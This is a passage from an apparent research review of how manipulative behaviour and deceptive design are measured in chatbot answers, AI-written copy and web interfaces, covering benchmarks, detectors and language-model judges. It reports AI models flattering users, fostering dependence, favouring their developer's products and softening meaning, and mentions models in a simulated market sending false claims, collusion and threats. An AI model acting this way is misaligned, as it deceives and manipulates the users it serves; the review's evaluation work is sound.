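| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship | A lonely user asks for company | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content | Write an essay in which a doctor recommends starvation diets | 55% |
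| Anthropomorphization | Implying that the chatbot is a person | Ask whether the chatbot is an empathetic person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | Ask for the best chatbot | 29% |
| Sycophancy | Shading the truth to confirm the user's beliefs | The user argues that the Earth is flat | 13% |

The team described each category, wrote example prompts by hand and had language models generate more, then reviewed the new prompts and rephrased some of them. Each of 14 models answered the final 660 prompts once, giving the judges 9,240 answers to label. The judges flagged 48% of the answers overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, at 30%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B shared the highest, at 61%.

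The team wrote the prompts to bring out these behaviours, so 48% is not how often a chatbot manipulates people in ordinary use. The figure also depends on which of the three judges labelled the answers. It matches GPT-4o's labels, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's labels for the same answers average 32%. For sneaking, the figures are 79% and 49%. Labelling sneaking takes a lot of judgment, because the judge has to decide how far a model can soften a sentence before its meaning changes.

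### Does harmful generation belong?

Kran and colleagues include harmful generation because misinformation, offensive content and instructions for crimes put users at direct risk, and because they see no possible benefit in it. These are good reasons to measure harmful generation, but not to call it manipulation. Kran and colleagues define dark patterns in the paper's introduction as practices that manipulate users against their intention, and a user who asks for an essay praising starvation diets and gets one has not been manipulated in that way.

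The essay could still manipulate its readers, since it uses a doctor's authority to support a false claim, so it is relevant to a benchmark of artifacts. But to score it for manipulation, an annotator would have to judge its effect on readers. Under the DarkBench label, an annotator judges only whether the content is potentially harmful, so advice on committing a crime also counts, even if it is accurate and addressed to the person who asked.

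Dropping the harmful generation category lowers the overall average only from 48% to 47%, but it can change which model looks worse. GPT-4o falls from 55% to 50%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash rises from 53% to 57%.

### Why a later benchmark reports much lower rates

*DarkBench+*, presented by Liu, Jing and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2026, extends DarkBench to 10 categories and 24 subcategories, with 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. Four categories are new. Asymmetry abuse covers models that exploit a user's admitted ignorance to recommend what benefits the developer or a third party. Substantive evasion covers models that avoid a difficult question while appearing to answer it. The other two apply only to reasoning models. In credibility hijacking, the displayed reasoning makes an answer look more reliable than it is, and in sophistry, the reasoning relies on fallacies or selective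 evidence.

DarkBench+ tested nearly 40 models and found average manipulation rates of 28.2% in Chinese and 28.9% in English. These results do not necessarily mean that models have become much less manipulative since the first benchmark, even though anthropomorphization averaged 35% in DarkBench and only 4.2% (Chinese) and 2.1% (English) in DarkBench+.

Two models that appear in both sets of results suggest otherwise. The table gives the English results for DarkBench+.

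| Category | GPT-4o, DarkBench | GPT-4o, DarkBench+ | Llama 3 70B, DarkBench | Llama 3 70B, DarkBench+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropomorphization | 33% | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Brand bias | 63% | 3% | 26% | 18% |
| Harmful generation | 80% | 35% | 68% | 31% |
| Sneaking | 52% | 25% | 90% | 71% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 2% | 24% | 5% |
| User retention | 84% | 36% | 97% | 65% |

OpenAI may have updated GPT-4o between the two studies. But Llama 3 70B is downloadable, so if both teams used the same release, the model can't have improved, and the difference in its results must come from the prompts and the judging.

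The DarkBench+ team wrote new prompts in Chinese and then translated them. The benchmark counts a pattern only when a majority of three judges finds it. Stricter judging explains some of the gap but probably not all of it, since even the strictest judge in DarkBench found anthropomorphization in 37% of Llama's answers. The team also excluded safety refusals, which should have raised the rates, because most refusals would have counted as showing no pattern. Separating the effects of the prompts and the judging would require running both sets of prompts on one model and scoring all the answers with the same judges.

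### Persuasion techniques and manipulation tactics

Propaganda researchers have been labelling text for longer. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Propaganda in News Articles* (2019) labelled fragments of 451 articles with 18 propaganda techniques. Later lists from SemEval, an annual series of language technology competitions, are slightly longer. *SemEval-2021 Task 6* (2021) had 22 techniques for internet memes, and the 2023 competition had 23 in six broader classes, as *SheffieldVeraAI at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) describes.

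Some of these techniques apply well to marketing copy. "Everyone is switching to this brand" is a bandwagon appeal, and "dentists recommend it" is an appeal to authority. But the lists cover persuasion in general, including common techniques such as slogans, so an annotator who counted every technique would flag nearly all advertising, honest or not.

The agreement figures for these lists are respectable, but they don't transfer easily. In the 2021 task, one annotator reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.83 against the final labels, which the team had consolidated from the annotators' work. This is easier than matching another person who works alone. *Detecting Propaganda Techniques in Code-Switched Social Media Text* (2023) reports an alpha of 0.76 between two annotators on posts that mix languages. That dataset contains 693 instances of loaded language and 563 of name-calling, but only 12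 appeals to authority and four bandwagon appeals, so the alpha shows very little about the techniques that advertisers use most. The 2019 team judged the task unsuitable for crowdsourcing because annotators need a long time to learn all the techniques.

A third group of researchers starts from psychology. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) labels dialogues from the reality show *Survivor* using a list of 11 manipulation techniques, including shaming, denial and feigning innocence. Shaming has an obvious equivalent in a cancellation message, but feigning innocence doesn't, because an annotator would need to know what the speaker had done and see how they reacted to an accusation. *CogManip* (2026) tests 13 models for manipulative behaviour over several turns of conversation, with GPT-4o as both simulated user and judge.

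### How well do people agree about text?

Agreement on text is often lower than the best results for interfaces. In the co-writing study *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?*, the three authors judged 24 writing sessions with Google's Gemini 3 Flash. After meeting to align their criteria, they labelled every session independently. Each session included a message meant to trigger each pattern. For sycophancy, the user proposed brushing their teeth with soda and asked whether that was creative.

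| Pattern | Sessions with the pattern, by majority vote | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Tone policing (softening the emotional tone) | 5 | 0.630 |
| Moralizing (adding lessons nobody asked for) | 6 | 0.446 |
| Anchoring (clinging to earlier ideas) | 10 | 0.385 |
| Loop of death (repeating the same suggestions) | 8 | 0.365 |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement or praise) | 22 | 0.111 |

*Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* attributes the low figure for sycophancy to its high prevalence and to the annotators' disagreement about how much agreeableness was excessive. The published numbers allow a rough check on how much each contributed. They are consistent with split votes in five sessions for tone policing and in either seven or 12 for sycophancy. If it was seven, the annotators found the two patterns almost equally easy to judge, and prevalence explains most of the gap between 0.630 for tone policing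 and 0.111 for sycophancy. If it was 12, they disagreed much more about sycophancy.

In a larger study by Khanna and colleagues, five students each labelled 220 dialogues after training and with a reference manual. Their agreement on whether a dialogue was manipulative was low (Fleiss' kappa of 0.429), and rarity can't explain this because half of the dialogues were manipulative. The students found anger, shaming and persuasion fairly easy to identify, but accusation, denial and feigning innocence hard. An accusation or denial may be honest, and the words alone may not show whether it is.

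Agreement is highest for conversations where researchers planted the manipulation. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o help people plan a trip or prepare a presentation, and instructed it to use a particular manipulative pattern at fixed turns. For anthropomorphization, it had to claim a lived memory, such as the smell of bread. For brand bias, it had to describe one option warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence.

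Two of the researchers then labelled 150 turns without knowing which ones contained a planted pattern. Each coder confirmed 45 of the 51 turns with a planted pattern, including 40 that both confirmed. Each also flagged two of the 99 neutral turns. Cohen's kappa between the coders was 0.78 for whether a turn contained a pattern and 0.77 for which pattern it was. Both coders recognised all 12 cases of harmful generation. Of the eight cases of sneaking, defined here as introducing a topic the user had never raised, one coder recognised five and the other seven. The coders saw only the user's previous message and the reply, so they could not check whether the topic had come up earlier.

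As with Zhang's planted web pages, these figures probably overstate agreement on natural text. How the instructions define a pattern also affects how easy it is to label. For example, annotators can judge whether a text "claims a lived memory" much more easily than whether it "praises the user too much".

### What decides whether "Only 2 left" is deceptive?

No benchmark seems to score AI-written marketing copy for manipulation. The nearest dataset, *Dark patterns in e-commerce* (2022), contains 1,178 deceptive texts and 1,178 ordinary ones, all from real shopping websites. It labels "In Stock only 3 left" as deceptive. The label follows Mathur's broad definition, so it applies even if the shop really had only three left. A classifier trained on such labels learns to associate urgent wording with deception. In *Why is the User Interface a Dark Pattern?* (2024), words such as "limited", "expire"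 and "hurry" made the model more likely to classify a text as deceptive.

The ontology requires a false or misleading claim, which the wording alone can't establish. For example, if a model writes "Only 2 left" for a pair of shoes, an annotator can't tell whether that is true without knowing how many pairs are in stock.

| What the shop's records show | Mathur's 2019 taxonomy | Gray and colleagues' ontology |
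|---|---|---|
| Two pairs in stock and no more coming | Deceptive | Not deceptive |
| 340 pairs in stock | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Two pairs in stock and 500 arriving tomorrow | Deceptive | Arguably misleading |
| No records, because the shop is invented | Deceptive | Cannot tell |

The last row describes most tests of AI models. If the prompt doesn't mention stock, an annotator can record that the model made up the stock number, but not that the number is false. In a real shop, a sentence that was accurate when the model wrote it can also become false if the shop restocks and leaves the text on the page.

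Other kinds of copy depend on outside facts to different degrees.

| Copy | What an annotator needs |
|---|---|
| "12 people are viewing this" | The site's visitor records |
| "If you cancel, we will delete your past orders" | The shop's actual policy |
| "Sale ends soon" | The text shows that there is no date, but only the price history shows whether the sale ends |
| "No thanks, I like paying full price" | The wording alone |

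The third example can be partly scored from the text. *Dark Patterns at Scale*, which reported the 2019 crawl, classified limited-time messages like this one as hiding information because they announce a deadline without giving it. An annotator can score that omission and leave open whether the deadline exists.

### Checking the claims against records

In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated market, so the facts needed to check claims were available. Models ran competing vending-machine businesses for a simulated year and sent one another 2,583 emails. A judge first labelled each email from its text. A model then listed the checkable claims, such as those about prices, stock and past payments, and ordinary code compared them with the simulation's records. An email with a materially false claim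 was labelled materially false, even if the judge had labelled it differently.

The method classed 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, meaning they contained false claims, manipulation, collusion or threats. False claims accounted for about 65% of these. The team then repeated the process with two other judges and examined 472 disagreements over the flagged emails. In 339 of them, one judge had missed a checkable claim. In only two cases, both judges picked out comparable claims but the code produced different results. Disagreements about interpretation were concentrated in manipulation, which the team defined to include artificial urgency and framing that misleads without being demonstrably false. Records can therefore show whether a scarcity claim is true, but they help much less in deciding whether a true message applies unfair pressure.

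These emails were sent between businesses, not to consumers. For advertisements, researchers usually check the copy against a brief instead of the records. The brief describes the product, and the copy must not make claims beyond that description. In *Design Your Ad* (2026), human reviewers rejected any text with a selling point that was exaggerated or missing from the supplied list. They rejected an ad for a sealant because the model had written "Permanently Resists Discoloration" when the listed feature was "Resists Discoloration". This test is strict and fairly clear, but it only measures whether the copy stays within the brief, which can itself be incomplete or dishonest.

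El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used a similar test to study whether competition makes sales copy less honest. They trained two small models on the preferences of simulated customers, and a judge compared the models' pitches with the product descriptions. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the description didn't mention the material. El and Zou call this a clear misrepresentation, but the case may be silicone, so "unsupported" would be a safer label than "false".

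Their abstract reports a 14% rise in deceptive marketing for Llama 3.1 8B. The underlying rate rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 pitches per 1,024 products, and it was the same before and after training in two of the judge's three runs. The other model, Qwen3 8B, started at 0.91% and rose to 1.27% or 1.43%, depending on the training method. The evidence suggests that misrepresentation increased in both models, but the relative increases make small absolute changes look large.

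Commercial reviews of AI-written ads are much bigger, but they look for other things. In *LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale*, Liu, Tahmasbi and colleagues (2025) had people review 150,000 ad texts that a Claude model had written for a large online retailer. The reviewers accepted 97.2% and rejected most of the others for being irrelevant or too specific. "Over claim" accounted for 13.9% of rejections, or about 0.4% of all the texts.

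The true share may be higher. The team checked a sample of the decisions and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were mistakes. If these rates hold for the full set, reviewers correctly rejected about 3,000 texts and wrongly accepted about 4,400. They therefore caught only about 40% of the texts that broke the rules, even though more than 96% of their decisions were correct.

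A check against a brief or a shop's records also can't detect pressure that involves no false claim. *LLM-Generated Ads* (2025) tested ads built on scarcity, consensus and authority, which it treated as ordinary persuasion principles. An ad that used all three truthfully would pass every factual check, as would the cancellation dialog.

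## How well do automated detectors find deceptive design in interfaces?

The cancellation dialog would pass any check of its wording, so a detector also has to examine its layout. *Emergent Dark Patterns in AI-Generated User Interfaces* (Pandey, 2026) presents DarkPatternDetector, which does this by measuring the page's code. The tool loads a page in an automated browser and scrolls and clicks to reveal hidden elements. It then uses fixed thresholds to find elements whose salience (size multiplied by colour contrast) is more than two standard deviations above the page's average, tasks that take more than three extra clicks, and close buttons that are nearly transparent or off the screen. For text, a trained classifier estimates the probability that a passage is coercive or misleading. The tool flags the passage if this probability is at least 75% and the wording is either clearly negative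 or full of urgent words.

"Keep my benefits" is neither negative nor urgent, so the text rule would not flag it. The salience rule might also fail to flag the oversized button, because it only flags values more than two standard deviations above the average, and no value can be that high in a group of five or fewer elements. A whole page has enough elements, but a dialog tested on its own may not.

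Pandey reports a precision (the share of flagged pages that really are deceptive) of 0.91 and a recall (sensitivity) of 0.88. The test set had 1,050 deceptive pages and 1,050 benign ones. Two experts verified the deceptive pages, with a kappa of 0.87, but Pandey describes no such check of the benign pages. If some of the benign pages contained unnoticed deceptive designs, flagging them would have counted as an error. The pages came from shopping, education, software and gaming sites, and despite the paper's title, Pandey doesn't describe them as AI-generated.

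About 7% of results were false positives, mostly assertive but legitimate pop-ups, cookie banners and welcome screens. Most of the deceptive designs the tool missed were several clicks deep, where its scripted browsing didn't reach.

### From image analysis to multimodal models

Other detectors work from screenshots. AidUI, released in 2023, finds visual cues and text in the image, then analyses their position, wording and colour. When Shi and colleagues tested it, AidUI flagged 84% of deceptive screenshots but also 54% of clean ones. Newer computer-vision detectors include the real-time system in *Building UI/UX Dataset for Dark Pattern Detection* (Jang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025).

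Shi's team built DPGuard, a two-stage detector. First, an image classifier that the team trained on labelled screenshots decides whether a screen contains any deceptive design. If it does, GPT-4o names the patterns. To find a good prompt for GPT-4o, the team had it reword a simple one over 25 rounds, tested the versions on batches of about 100 images, and kept the best.

The classifier had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.87. GPT-4o did worse on the same yes-or-no question, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.75. Its precision was 0.38, compared with the classifier's 0.86, mostly because a smaller share of its test cases were deceptive. The published figures imply a share of about 16% for GPT-4o and 48% for the classifier. With the classifier's mix of cases, GPT-4o's precision would have been about 0.75.

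Identifying which deceptive pattern an interface uses is harder than detecting that it uses one. Shi and colleagues measure identification with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and recall are both high. DPGuard's average score across categories was 0.35 on websites and 0.44 on mobile apps. On websites, it scored 0.81 for disguised ads, 0.44 for false hierarchy and 0.25 for hidden costs. UIGuard, an older detector with handwritten rules, scored higher than DPGuard on small close buttons in mobile apps (0.94 against 0.49), probably because a rule can measure a button's size directly.

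*DeceptiLens* (Kocyigit, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) asks GPT-4o about one deceptive pattern at a time. It retrieves a relevant definition or example from the research literature and sends it to the model with a screenshot of the interface. GPT-4o then lists measurable features, analyses them step by step, and gives a conclusion with a reference. Fourteen academics who had published on deceptive design judged the same screenshots, with three assigned to each.

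The experts agreed unanimously on only 72% of the screenshots, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.57. The published percentages fit the following counts.

| | Experts unanimous | Experts split | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshots | 53 | 21 | 74 |
| Pattern present, and GPT-4o found it | 38 of 38 | 11 of 13 | 49 of 51 |
| Pattern absent, and GPT-4o agreed | 9 of 15 | 1 of 8 | 10 of 23 |
| Accuracy | 89% | 57% | 80% |

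Kocyigit and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 91%, which can't be right because it is higher than the accuracy on either group. They also report a kappa of 57% for the split cases, but that figure is the accuracy. The kappa calculated from the counts is about −0.03, no better than chance. They conclude that the system is about as accurate as human experts. GPT-4o missed almost nothing, but it reported a pattern in more than half of the cases where the experts saw none. However, the team had deliberately included lookalikes among these cases, and some contained a different deceptive design from the one GPT-4o was asked about.

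The more recent *UX experts vs. AI* (Nwokeji, Nkwo and colleagues, 2026) tests human experts and AI models on different images. The experts look for deceptive designs in 200 interface images generated with GPT-4.1, in matched deceptive and clean pairs, and the models look for them in 200 human-made screenshots from AidUI's dataset. This shows how each copes with unfamiliar material, but comparing them fairly would require both to judge all 400 images, because a difference in scores may mean only that one set was easier.

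### Agents that walk through a process

Unlike a detector that only sees screenshots, a browsing agent can follow links. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5 control of a browser and had it follow the same steps as the human annotators on 456 data brokers' websites. It looked for the privacy policy, searched for ways to request a copy of one's data, and explored the request form without submitting it. For each website, it recorded the request methods and form fields, marked whether each of eight patterns was present, and gave evidence for every pattern it found.

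The team compared four prompts, each adding to the one before, on the 100 websites with human labels. Most of these labels came from a single annotator.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and definitions | 70.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Plus the role of an auditor | 63.6% | 49.9% | 73.3% |
| Plus example scenarios | 83.5% | 79.9% | 74.0% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning for each example | 86.7% | 88.0% | 74.4% |

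Telling the agent that it was an auditor made it flag more problems but lowered its accuracy. The examples helped most, mainly by reducing false alarms. Step-by-step reasoning brought a further gain, but that could be chance. Many of the examples came from the same 100 websites used to test the prompts, so the agent might do worse on problems that its examples don't describe, even though the researchers removed details about individual brokers. The other 356 websites have no human labels, so they can't be used to check this.

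Results under the last prompt varied widely between patterns.

| Pattern | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Visual prominence | 84.0% | 100.0% |
| Adding steps | 95.2% | 90.9% |
| Creating barriers | 91.3% | 85.7% |
| Feedforward ambiguity | 94.1% | 76.2% |
| Information without context | 93.3% | 75.7% |
| Privacy mazes | 61.5% | 72.7% |
| Conflicting information | 95.7% | 71.0% |
| Hidden information | 85.0% | 40.5% |

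The agent did best on patterns visible on one screen. It missed most hidden information, and Sun and colleagues think this is partly because it didn't expand collapsed sections or notice disguised links. They also suspect it lost track of earlier pages during long sessions, which would make contradictions between pages harder to find. The agent also misjudged some things it had seen, such as whether a demand for government identification was excessive.

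These misses can distort estimates of how common a pattern is. Judging from the precision, recall and accuracy for hidden information, the annotators found it in about 45% of the labelled processes, but the agent flagged only about 21%. The agent also flagged 21% on the unlabelled websites, so the true share there may be twice as high.

These figures cover only the processes that the agent completed. Its software reported success on 95% of the labelled websites, but by the team's stricter check it succeeded on 87% of them and on 79% of the other 356 websites. Crashes, timeouts and network problems caused 27% of the failures, and security barriers such as CAPTCHAs caused 26%. In another 24%, the agent reached the form but didn't reveal all its fields or later steps. The remaining failures involved finding the request page, reading formats such as PDFs, or the agent's own planning. If the unfinished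 processes contained patterns as often as the others, counting them as misses would lower recall on the labelled websites from 74% to about 65%.

The true loss could be larger, because a request page that the agent can't find may itself be a privacy maze. Sun and colleagues couldn't distinguish such mazes from failures by the agent, so they counted these cases as agent failures. They recommend using the agent, which costs about $0.52 per website, to select cases for human reviewers.

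Agents also have to recognise deceptive designs to avoid them. *DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) mainly tested whether such designs steer agents, but separately asked four models to identify the pattern at each step of a task.

| Model | Tasks with at least one correct identification | Steps with a correct identification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 61% |
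| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 39% |

GPT-4o ranks best on one measure and worst on the other. The task measure is easier to score well on, because a model that recognises the pattern at one step gets full credit even if it misses the pattern at every other step. The step measure is more relevant to a benchmark that scores each artifact once.

Neither measure counts false alarms on clean pages, although the team could have tested for them using the clean versions of its 600 generated tasks. Cuvin and colleagues also tried warning agents about the pattern on a page, but they always supplied the right warning, as a perfect detector would. The improvement they found therefore doesn't show that real detectors are good enough to protect agents.

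### Where the errors come from

The models in these studies are no longer the newest, and more capable ones should reduce some of these errors. But several causes of the errors are in the material or the labels.

| Cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Missing elements | A free-trial screen doesn't show the price after the trial |
| Visual salience | A misleading colour gradient makes one option stand out, but the code measurements don't capture it |
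| Processes with several steps | One page accepts requests by email, while another accepts only a web form |
| Facts outside the page | A screenshot shows a countdown timer, but not whether the offer really ends |
| Rare categories | Shi's mobile data contain seven examples of price comparison prevention |
| Noisy reference labels | The literature lists a design as a disguised ad, but two of three experts disagree |

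As with human annotators, a specific question such as "Does this screen state the price after the trial?" should help a detector find an omission. Screenshots can help it detect some visual tricks that measurements of the code miss. Sun's agent found every case of visual prominence, where something on the page stands out too much, but often missed links that were too faint. In the cancellation dialog, a detector might therefore detect the bright button but miss the pale link.

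Better image recognition won't let a detector check claims that depend on facts outside the page. In interviews about DeceptiLens's explanations, one expert objected that "the AI cannot know if the claim is false or truthful". A detector should be able to answer "cannot tell", as in the scoring sheet for the dialog, and a benchmark should not count this answer as an error when the material doesn't contain enough information to decide.

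DPGuard scored zero at detecting price comparison prevention in mobile apps, but seven examples are too few to reliably show how it would do on others. Shi and colleagues give no separate scores for sneak into basket (seven examples in the whole dataset) or trick questions (ten). DPGuard also scored zero at detecting apps that make users watch ads to unlock features, even though there were 67 mobile examples.

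Noisy labels can make a detector look better or worse than it is. If the original label for the disputed advertisement is wrong, a detector trained on it learns the mistake and scores well for repeating it. Kocyigit's thesis reports noisy labels and limited coverage in existing datasets, and introduces a benchmark labelled by experts to address these problems. Experts can still disagree for good reasons, so evaluations should report a detector's results separately for unanimous and split cases.

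### What happens when deceptive designs are rare

Precision depends on how many of the tested artifacts are deceptive. Pandey's tool had a sensitivity of 0.88 and a false-positive rate of about 7%. If these rates also held for AI-generated components, and 50 components in a batch of 1,000 contained deceptive designs, the tool would find 44 of the 50 (0.88 × 50) and wrongly flag about 67 of the 950 clean ones (0.07 × 950). Only 44 of the roughly 111 flagged components would be deceptive, a precision of about 40%.

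| Prevalence | True cases flagged, per 1,000 components | Clean components flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 440 | 35 | 93% |
| 20% | 176 | 56 | 76% |
| 5% | 44 | 67 | 40% |
| 1% | 9 | 69 | 11% |

The first row is close to Pandey's test set, which is why the reported precision was so high. If the 7% false-positive rate is rounded down or slightly too low, fewer flags would be correct at 5% prevalence. Pandey's precision of 0.91 implies a specificity nearer 0.91, and then only about 35% of flags would be correct.

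More than half of the components in Chen and colleagues' audit had at least one deceptive design, so a detector that only checked whether a component had any would face a much easier task. False positives become a problem again when researchers look at a single pattern or a type of component that is less often deceptive. Only 5.6% of the search panels in that audit were deceptive, but a detector with Pandey's error rates would flag about 12% of all search panels, more than twice the true share.

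False alarms also make the relative difference between models look smaller. If one model produces deceptive designs in 5% of its components and another in 2.5%, the detector would flag about 11% and 9%. Human reviewers can remove the false alarms by checking everything the detector flags.

### Correcting pages without detecting patterns first

In *Don't Detect, Just Correct*, Schäfer, Preuschoff and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o to fix web pages without first labelling their deceptive elements. They wrote 22 manipulative web designs and four fair ones, and sent the HTML of each to the model with the request "Make that less manipulative". They fed the result back with the same request, for ten rounds in all, and repeated the process five times. After studying the errors, they added 12 rules to the first prompt and ran the experiment again. Both prompts worked best after three rounds.

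| Result after three rounds | Minimal prompt | Improved prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulation fully removed | 45% | 72% |
| Manipulation partly removed | 24% | 19% |
| Little change, or slightly worse | 15% | 6% |
| Page broken, facts invented or manipulation much worse | 16% | 3% |

The improved results probably overstate how well the method works. The team wrote the 12 rules in response to errors on these 26 designs and then tested them on the same designs. Two researchers had to agree on each rating for the minimal prompt, but only one rated the results of the improved prompt.

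GPT-4o sometimes added new deceptive designs. When it removed shaming text under the minimal prompt, it often made one button look greyed out. Under both prompts, it sometimes invented a promise that customers could cancel a subscription at any time, which could mislead them more than the original page did. Schäfer and colleagues don't report how often it added a new pattern. The last row of the table doesn't show this rate either, because it includes broken pages, and a page that lost one pattern and gained another might still count as partly improved.

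The minimal prompt also often made fair designs worse, and only 44% of their redesigns avoided this. The improved prompt made a fair design worse only once. But none of the four fair designs seems to have tested the hardest case, a true message that looks manipulative. GPT-4o usually removed limited-time and high-demand messages within two rounds, and it could not check whether a real shop's message was accurate, so customers could lose a warning they needed.

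The experiment covered seven patterns based on wording or appearance. The team left out patterns such as roach motels and forced registration because changing a page's HTML often can't remove them. GPT-4o could make the pale "Cancel" link as large as the button beside it, but it couldn't remove a rule, enforced by the shop's server, that customers must phone customer service to end their membership.

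## When can a language model replace human annotators?

A language model judge that reads only text needs no browser or screenshots, so researchers can use one to label thousands of answers at little cost. Its labels are close to human labels when a criterion is concrete, but much less so when the criterion is whether a text goes too far. Such judges are also better at ranking models than at measuring how often each model's output is manipulative.

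Kran and colleagues had three people label 1,680 of DarkBench's chatbot answers for the benchmark's six categories. The appendix compares these labels with those of three language models used as judges, which the table lists in this order: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o.

| Category | Kappa between judge and humans | Rate according to each judge | Approximate human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
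| Harmful generation | 0.98 / 0.90 / 0.96 | 56% / 50% / 55% | Similar |
| Anthropomorphization | 0.75 / 0.64 / 0.69 | 18% / 40% / 35% | 27% |
| User retention | 0.62 / 0.72 / 0.66 | 49% / 73% / 77% | 67% |
| Sycophancy | 0.57 / 0.27 / 0.73 | 4% / 8% / 13% | 8% |
| Brand bias | 0.49 / 0.49 / 0.44 | 15% / 19% / 29% | 14% |
| Sneaking | 0.56 / 0.46 / 0.42 | 49% / 66% / 79% | 52% |
| All categories | 0.75 / 0.70 / 0.71 | 32% / 43% / 48% | 35% |

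The last column estimates how often the humans found each pattern, which Kran and colleagues don't report. The estimate is calculated from three other measures of agreement that they do report, assuming that "agreement on yes" means the judge's sensitivity. This assumption is consistent with the judges' own rates, and all three judges' figures give nearly the same human rate in each category.

The headline results use GPT-4o's labels. GPT-4o marked sneaking about one and a half times as often as the human annotators did, and brand bias about twice as often. Claude's rates were closer to the human rates in both categories, but it missed many cases of user retention and about half the cases of sycophancy.

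A judge can also match the human rate while flagging different answers. Gemini flagged sycophancy at the same rate as the humans, 8%, but it found only 35% of the cases the humans found, and about two thirds of its flags were false. Its raw agreement with the humans was still 89% because sycophancy is rare.

The overall kappas of 0.70 to 0.75 look respectable partly because they include harmful generation, the category least related to manipulation. Kran and colleagues don't report how well the three human annotators agreed with each other, so the low kappas for sneaking could mean either that the models judge it poorly or that people also disagree about it.

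### Does the ranking of models survive?

The three judges rank DarkBench's 14 models in almost the same order by average dark-pattern rate, with rank correlations of at least 0.98 (1 means identical order). All three give the four Claude models the lowest rates and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B the highest. Any of the judges is therefore enough to identify which models did worst overall.

Rankings on a single category are less stable. For sneaking, the correlations fall to between 0.66 and 0.92. Gemini 1.5 Pro has the second-highest rate when Claude annotates and ties for the highest when GPT-4o does, but has the sixth-lowest when Gemini 1.5 Pro itself annotates.

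Judges may favour their own family of models. Kran and colleagues report one possible case, in which the Gemini judge was lenient towards Gemini models on brand bias. The published rates suggest a modest effect. The Gemini judge gave Gemini models a brand bias rate 7 percentage points below the average of the other models, while the Claude judge put them 4 points below and GPT-4o put them 4 points above. Gemini's leniency is therefore about 3 points relative to the Claude judge and about 10 relative to GPT-4o.

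Favouritism also doesn't explain why the Claude models did best. Their lead over the other models is 17 points with the Claude judge, 18 with Gemini and 22 with GPT-4o.

### A favourable case with newer judges

DarkBench's judges date from 2024. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used newer ones to test whether chatbots encourage users to treat them as people or to depend on them. Its main judge, Claude Opus 4.6, checks answers for nine behaviours, such as flattery and attempts to prolong the conversation. Six people labelled 90 answers, with two people labelling each answer. The judge's kappa with the humans was 0.71, close to the 0.76 between the humans.

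A second study with 180 new answers was a little less favourable, with a kappa of 0.65 for the judge and 0.73 for the humans. The other judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, did worse, at 0.59 and 0.44. A good result for one judge therefore doesn't mean another will do as well, even with the same instructions.

Agreement varied between behaviours in the same pattern as in DarkBench. On whether a chatbot had invented personal experiences, Claude agreed with the humans 97.5% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (95%). On flattery, the humans agreed with each other 90% of the time, but no judge agreed with them more than 70% of the time. Flattery seems to have been harder for the judges than for people, although the human figures come from only 20 answers per behaviour.

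When all three judges scored the same answers from 26 models, their rankings were again nearly the same (correlations of at least 0.96), but their estimates of how often the models violated the checks differed. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that Claude Opus 5.5 violated 28.5% of the checks, while GPT-5.4 put the figure at 41.2%. For attempts to prolong the conversation, the average rate was 49% with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge and 79% with GPT-5.4.

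One likely reason is that Huang and colleagues revised the instructions until Claude's answers matched their reading of each behaviour, and other judges may have interpreted the wording differently. Claude may also have favoured models from its own family, but by a few points at most. A team that replaces its judge with a newer model should therefore rescore the old answers before reporting a trend.

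### Agreement among judges

Human labels are expensive, so some researchers rely on agreement among several language model judges. DarkBench+, for example, uses a majority vote. Voting removes errors that only one judge makes, but not errors that most of the judges share.

In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared the scores that three people and five LLM judges gave to 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table gives the average correlation between the scores of two LLM judges, two people, or an LLM judge and a person.

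| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | Judge and person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality (whether the answer meets checkable requirements) | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |

On task quality, a model judge agrees with a person 88% as much as another person does. On the other two criteria, which the researchers class as subjective, the figures are only 58% and 66%. The judges still agree with one another on these two criteria about as much as people do, so someone who saw only the judges' scores could not detect the gap.

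Averaging the scores of two model judges was enough to match a person on task quality, but the researchers estimate that no number of these judges would match a person on the subjective criteria. The study didn't cover manipulation, but deciding whether a truthful cancellation message applies unfair pressure is more like scoring the subjective criteria than scoring task quality, which can be checked.

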